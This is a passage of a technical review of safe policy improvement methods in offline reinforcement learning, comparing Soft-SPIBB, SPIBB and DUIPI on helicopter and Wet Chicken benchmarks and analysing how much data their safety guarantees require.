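where d is the ordinary straight-line distance between two states. A record from the same state counts as 1, a record at a distance of 0.1 counts as a half, and one at 0.2 or more counts as nothing. The error function is then 1/√Ñ(s,a). No safety guarantee applies to this version. The pseudo-count is a rule of thumb that makes sense only when nearby states behave alike, and the network's estimates have no known error bound.

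The test task was a simulated helicopter that starts at a random place and speed inside a box. It has nine actions, since it can thrust forwards, backwards or not at all in each of two dimensions, and random noise disturbs its motion. An episode ends at the edge of the box, with a reward that depends on how close the helicopter is to the top right corner, or with a reward of −1 if it flies too fast. The baseline was a DQN trained by trial and error and then made partly random. It had a mean return of 2.30 and a 10%-CVaR of 1.59. With the best setting found for each algorithm, the results were:

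| Transitions in the dataset | Approx-Soft-SPIBB-DQN | SPIBB-DQN | RaMDP-DQN | Ordinary DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.72 / 1.88 | 2.74 / 1.91 | not given | −0.91 / −1.00 |
| 3,000 | 3.23 / 2.38 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 0.85 / −0.70 | −0.72 / −1.00 |
| 6,000 | 3.39 / 2.54 | 3.30 / 2.41 | not given | 0.07 / −1.00 |
| 10,000 | 3.61 / 2.69 | 3.39 / 2.46 | 3.21 / 1.65 | 0.22 / −1.00 |

The number before each slash is the mean, and the number after it is the 10%-CVaR. From 3,000 transitions on, even the worst tenth of the results for SPIBB-DQN and the soft version beat the baseline's mean. The hard cutoff is marginally ahead of the soft rule at 1,000 transitions. The soft rule's advantage grows with the dataset, but it is much smaller than the advantage of either method over an ordinary DQN.

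Each figure is based on 300 training runs, 15 on each of only 20 datasets. Safe policy improvement concerns how results vary across datasets, and 20 are too few to reliably detect a failure that occurs once in a hundred. The 10%-CVaR also includes some noise from testing, since even the baseline, a fixed policy that involves no training, has a 10%-CVaR 0.71 below its mean.

### The continuous version of Wet Chicken

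Scholl tried the same software on a version of Wet Chicken in which the boat's distance from the waterfall is continuous. Scholl used smaller networks and had time for only 100 trials per algorithm and a few settings. The worst 1% of 100 trials is a single trial, so Scholl reports only means and their standard errors. The baseline, again a partly random DQN, had a performance of 2.411.

| Algorithm | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
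|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 1.068 | 1.119 |
| RaMDP-DQN | 1.903 | 1.767 |
| SPIBB-DQN | 2.474 | 2.483 |
| Approx-Soft-SPIBB-DQN | 2.450 | 2.464 |
| Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB-DQN | 2.450 | 2.473 |

Only the three algorithms that restrict policies improved on the baseline, by 2 to 3%, and this time the hard cutoff did best. Scholl sees no clear preference among the three, but with standard errors of 0.003 to 0.005, the gap of 0.024 at 3,000 transitions is unlikely to be due to chance. The limited search for settings could explain the gap. Still, the evidence that the soft rule beats the hard cutoff comes mainly from finite processes, because the two tests with neural networks disagree.

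### When the baseline is unknown

All these experiments gave the algorithms the baseline's exact probabilities. Those probabilities are unknown when people made the recorded decisions, as in medicine. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* estimates them from the log as N(s,a)/N(s), the share of visits to state s in which action a followed, and uses uniform probabilities for states that never appear. In experiments on random finite processes and a task with continuous states, the method performed only slightly worse than when the baseline was known, and it clearly outperformed competing algorithms.

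Estimating the baseline from the log changes how the soft rule treats missing actions. With a known baseline, an action never logged in a visited state keeps its baseline probability. An estimated baseline gives that action a probability of 0, and the algorithm can't raise it because the action's error is infinite. The new policy therefore never takes an unlogged action in a visited state. This is usually safer, except when a state has so few visits that one of the baseline's main actions is missing from the log.

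### Where the comparison stands

Scholl and colleagues tested the three greedy soft algorithms in 2022, comparing them mostly with methods from 2010 to 2019, all applied to finite tables of states. The ranking does not carry over to current offline methods based on neural networks. Scholl listed a comparison with such methods as a next step, along with better pseudo-counts and a wider range of baselines. Deep-SPIBB, from 2022, already offers an alternative to the distance-based count. Lower-Approx-Soft-SPIBB is the strongest candidate in its family for a small finite problem with a known baseline, but the tests do not show whether a soft budget is better than a hard cutoff for larger problems.

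## How much data the guarantees need to be useful

The settings that gave the soft algorithms their best results carry no guarantee. With δ = 1, the corrected theorem promises nothing. Even if its bound always held, the budget of ε = 2 that Scholl and colleagues list for Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB on Random MDPs would permit a loss, at γ = 0.95, of

εG_max/(1 − γ) = 40·G_max.

No policy can lose more than 2G_max, so the bound rules something out only if

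ε < 2(1 − γ),

which is 0.1 at γ = 0.95 and 0.02 at γ = 0.99. The tuned budget is 20 times too large on Random MDPs and 10 times too large on Wet Chicken.

A smaller budget has to be made up for with data. Suppose two actions in a state have n independent returns each, and we want the budget to permit a complete switch from one to the other. This costs 2e_Q, so n must be at least 8L/ε², where L = log(2|S||A|/δ). If ζ is the largest loss we are willing to risk, then ε = ζ(1 − γ)/G_max, and the requirement becomes

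n ≥ 8·G_max²·L / (ζ²(1 − γ)²).

Halving the tolerated loss takes four times as many returns. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 takes 25 times as many, even if G_max and ζ stay the same.

### Testing the bounds on Wet Chicken

Scholl and colleagues reran the Wet Chicken benchmark with settings that give a meaningful bound. Returns lie between 0 and 80. Subtracting 2 from every reward shifts them to between −40 and 40 without changing the differences between policies, so G_max can be 40. With ε = 0.01, the largest permitted loss is 8. They chose δ so that the bound had to hold in at least 99% of runs.

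The baseline in this test picked a random action 20% of the time and scored 29.5, which puts the guaranteed minimum at 21.5. Choosing every action uniformly at random scores 20.7, so the guarantee rules out little more than a policy that performs as badly as random choice.

The table gives the 1%-CVaR over 10,000 runs. The last two columns are for DUIPI, which penalises the estimated variance of action values.

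| Steps in the log | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, e_Q | Adv-Approx-Soft-SPIBB, e_B | Guaranteed minimum for both | DUIPI | DUIPI's own bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| 10,000 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| 50,000 | 30.1 | 30.3 | 21.5 | 29.7 | 28.2 |
| 100,000 | 30.4 | 30.9 | 21.5 | 30.1 | 29.5 |
| 500,000 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 21.5 | 37.7 | 37.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 32.1 | 35.4 | 21.5 | 38.0 | 37.6 |

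The soft algorithm was safe throughout but improved very slowly. After a million steps, the 1%-CVaR had risen 19% of the way from the baseline to the optimum of 43.1 with e_Q, and 43% of the way with the variance-based e_B. A machine could plausibly collect that much data, since a controller that acts once a second takes a million steps in twelve days. But this river has only 25 states, and a larger problem would probably need more data.

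An example with one state shows why progress is slow. Suppose the log contains 100,000 visits to that state. The baseline's main action then has about 84,000 records, and each of the other four has about 4,000. With e_Q and δ = 0.01, the budget allows at most 0.12 of probability to move from the main action to one of the others. If the standard deviation of the returns is a tenth of G_max, using e_B instead raises this limit to 0.45.

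With e_Q, only the ratio of ε to the error function's constant matters, and this ratio is 135 times smaller at these settings than at the tuned values of ε = 1 and δ = 1. Because errors shrink with the square root of the count, the algorithm needs about 18,000 times as many records to make the same change with the guarantee, or more than 180,000 records for a change that takes ten at the tuned values.

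Tightening the guarantee further, to ε = 0.005, raises the guaranteed minimum to 25.5 but lowers the 1%-CVaR at a million steps from 32.1 to 30.9 with e_Q and from 35.4 to 33.2 with e_B. Raising the confidence by lowering δ to 0.001 reduces the CVaR only from 32.1 to 31.9 with e_Q and from 35.4 to 34.9 with e_B, because δ enters through a logarithm. For e_Q, a tenfold reduction in δ has the same effect as cutting ε by about 10%.

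Scholl also reports that the one-step version did essentially as well as the full algorithm in this test, probably because the budget was too small for later rounds of policy iteration to improve the policy further. No run fell below the guaranteed minimum, although the theorem allows failures in 1% of runs.

The test did not strictly meet one condition of the theorem, because the log is a single trajectory and the returns overlap. Scholl therefore repeated the test with e_B, thinning the returns so that the correlation between neighbouring ones was at most 0.01. The new policies stayed closer to the baseline but still did better than those trained with e_Q and overlapping returns, which makes the results more credible.

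### What DUIPI's better figures rest on

DUIPI did far better from 500,000 steps on, and at a million steps its bound was only 0.4 below its 1%-CVaR. With the soft algorithm, the user fixes the permitted loss in advance, and more data allow the policy to change more. DUIPI's bound depends on estimated variance, so the user learns the bound only after training, and it rises as data accumulate.

Scholl and colleagues subtracted at least 2.33 standard deviations from each action value to get a bound meant to hold 99% of the time, which is right only if the values are normally distributed. DUIPI also estimates the standard deviation with a first-order approximation of how errors in rewards and transition probabilities affect the values. Its inventors found that the correlations it ignores mattered in a problem with 6 states and 2 actions but not in one with 18 states and 4 actions. The second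 result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the correlations matter in other problems.

DUIPI's bound held in every run here. However, 37.6 is an estimate of a minimum, while 21.5 follows from a theorem that assumes independent returns. DUIPI also needed a lot of data. With logs of up to 50,000 steps, it only removed the baseline's random actions. At a confidence level of 99.9%, it did the same with every log shorter than 500,000 steps, and its 1%-CVaR at 500,000 steps fell to 35.4.

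### The cutoff that Π_b-SPIBB would need

Π_b-SPIBB has a valid proof too, but Scholl and colleagues left it out of the test because the required cutoff was too high. Solving its guarantee for the cutoff gives

N_∧ = 32·V_max²·log( 2|S||A|·2^|S| / δ ) / (ζ²(1 − γ)²).

They report a cutoff of 1,832,114 for V_max = 20, |S| = 25, |A| = 5, ζ = 8 and δ = 0.05, but the correct figure is about 2.07 million. As printed, their formula gives about 103,000 because it omits the square on V_max. Laroche and colleagues include the square in the corresponding formula for plain planning in the estimated model. With the square, the reported cutoff corresponds to δ = 0.95, so the calculation probably used the confidence level instead of the failure probability.

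The correction does not change the conclusion. In this test the baseline takes each alternative action about 4% of the time, so an alternative reaches 2.07 million records only after 52 million visits to its state. Until then, Π_b-SPIBB returns the baseline in that state.

Even 2.07 million may be too low. Laroche and colleagues define V_max as a bound on returns, which would make it 40 here and raise the cutoff to 8.3 million. But any improvement that the new policy shows in the estimated model also counts toward their guarantee. If that improvement were 5, a cutoff of about 780,000 would give the same overall bound at V_max = 20, though the improvement can't be known before training.

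For the same permitted loss and δ, the soft rule needs about 680,000 returns for each of two actions to permit a complete switch. With V_max = 20 and G_max = 40, the two formulas differ only in their logarithms, which are 25.8 for Π_b-SPIBB and 8.5 for the soft rule, and the 2^|S| term accounts for the whole difference. More important in practice, the soft rule also allows partial switches. With 1% of those returns, about 6,800 per action, it can move a tenth of the probability.

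### Where the slack comes from

Most of the slack in the corrected theorem comes from its last step, which assumes that the new policy uses its whole budget in every state and that every estimate is wrong by its full margin in the harmful direction. On Wet Chicken, the policy would have to lose εG_max = 0.4 at every step for the total loss to reach 8. It loses nothing in states where it has not changed, so if it spent only a tenth of its discounted time in changed states, the loss would be at most 0.8.

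Using this fact requires a limit on how often the new policy visits each state. Scholl suggests estimating the visits from the model and bounding the error, but leaves this to later research. Scholl's sharper version of the theorem keeps the starting state's estimated gain, but that gain was at most 0.27 in this test, so the bound improved only from 8 below the baseline to 7.73 below at best.

Hoeffding's inequality also adds slack, because actual returns vary far less than it allows for. The rise from 32.1 to 35.4 at a million steps, when e_B replaces e_Q, shows that this slack matters.

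At δ = 0.01, the union bound over all 125 state-action pairs raises the logarithm in e_Q from 5.3 to 10.1, which increases the error by only 38%. Removing the union bound would have the same effect as raising ε from 0.01 to 0.0138.

### Tighter bounds since 2022

Later research has concentrated on the hard cutoff. *More for Less* (2023) removes the 2^|S| term from the guarantee for Π_b-SPIBB. Its proof replaces each transition that has many possible outcomes with a chain of two-outcome steps. Each step either moves to one of the possible next states or continues to a choice among the rest. This adds artificial states but leaves the value of every policy unchanged. With only two outcomes per step, the logarithm becomes log(8|S|²|A|²/δ), and the algorithm does not change. On Wet Chicken, the cutoff falls from 2.07 million to about 1.18 million.

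The reduction in required data grows with the number of states, because the old cutoff rises roughly in proportion to that number, while the new one rises only with its logarithm. A second bound in the same paper, based on the beta distribution, is tighter still. Even so, a problem with 100 states and 4 actions needs over 10 million records per state-action pair when V_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and the permitted loss is 0.1 with 90% confidence.

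This transformation does not improve the corrected soft theorem, because e_Q does not contain the 2^|S| term. Theorem 2 contains that term through e_P, but its reliance on Assumption 1 is a more serious problem.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) needs less data because it pools records from different states. If a machine component can fail in many states, and the user knows that the failure probability is the same in all of them, every record of that component helps to estimate that probability. In experiments, pooling records and removing actions that no optimal policy would take together reduced the data requirement by several orders of magnitude. Pooling is harder to combine with the corrected soft theorem, which relies on observed returns. A return depends on everything that happens after a state is visited, so two states with the same failure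 probability can still have quite different returns.

The closest relative of the corrected soft theorem comes from Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*. Their algorithm changes the policy only where some action has at least N_∧ records and an average observed return at least as high as the state's own average. Everywhere else it defers to the baseline, whose probabilities it does not need to know. The proof uses first-visit returns and the value-gap identity, much as Scholl's does, and for returns between 0 and V_max it limits the loss to

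(V_max/(1 − γ))·√( log(C/δ) / N_∧ ),

where C is the number of pairs that reach the cutoff.

For the Wet Chicken figures, with V_max = 80 and δ = 0.05, this requires a cutoff of 212,000 if ten pairs reach it and 313,000 if all 125 do. That is less than half of what the soft rule needs for a complete switch. Much of the saving comes from bounding the error in the difference between two averages directly, where the soft proof adds up a separate margin for each action. (The proof has a gap of its own: which pairs reach the cutoff depends on the same data as the returns, and the union bound ignores this.)

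Sharma and colleagues also used settings far outside the range of their theorem. They chose N_∧ = 20 for a grid of 100 cells. With δ = 0.05, the permitted loss then exceeds V_max for any discount factor above about 0.62. In May 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still described the amount of data needed for a tight guarantee as prohibitive.

None of these four papers applies its bound to the soft constraint. The easiest idea to carry over would be to give all but the well-recorded pairs an infinite error, so that the union bound counts only the well-recorded ones. If ten of the 125 pairs on Wet Chicken were well recorded, e_Q would shrink by 13% at δ = 0.01. That would help no more than raising ε from 0.01 to 0.0115, and a proof would first have to deal with the dependence between counts and returns.
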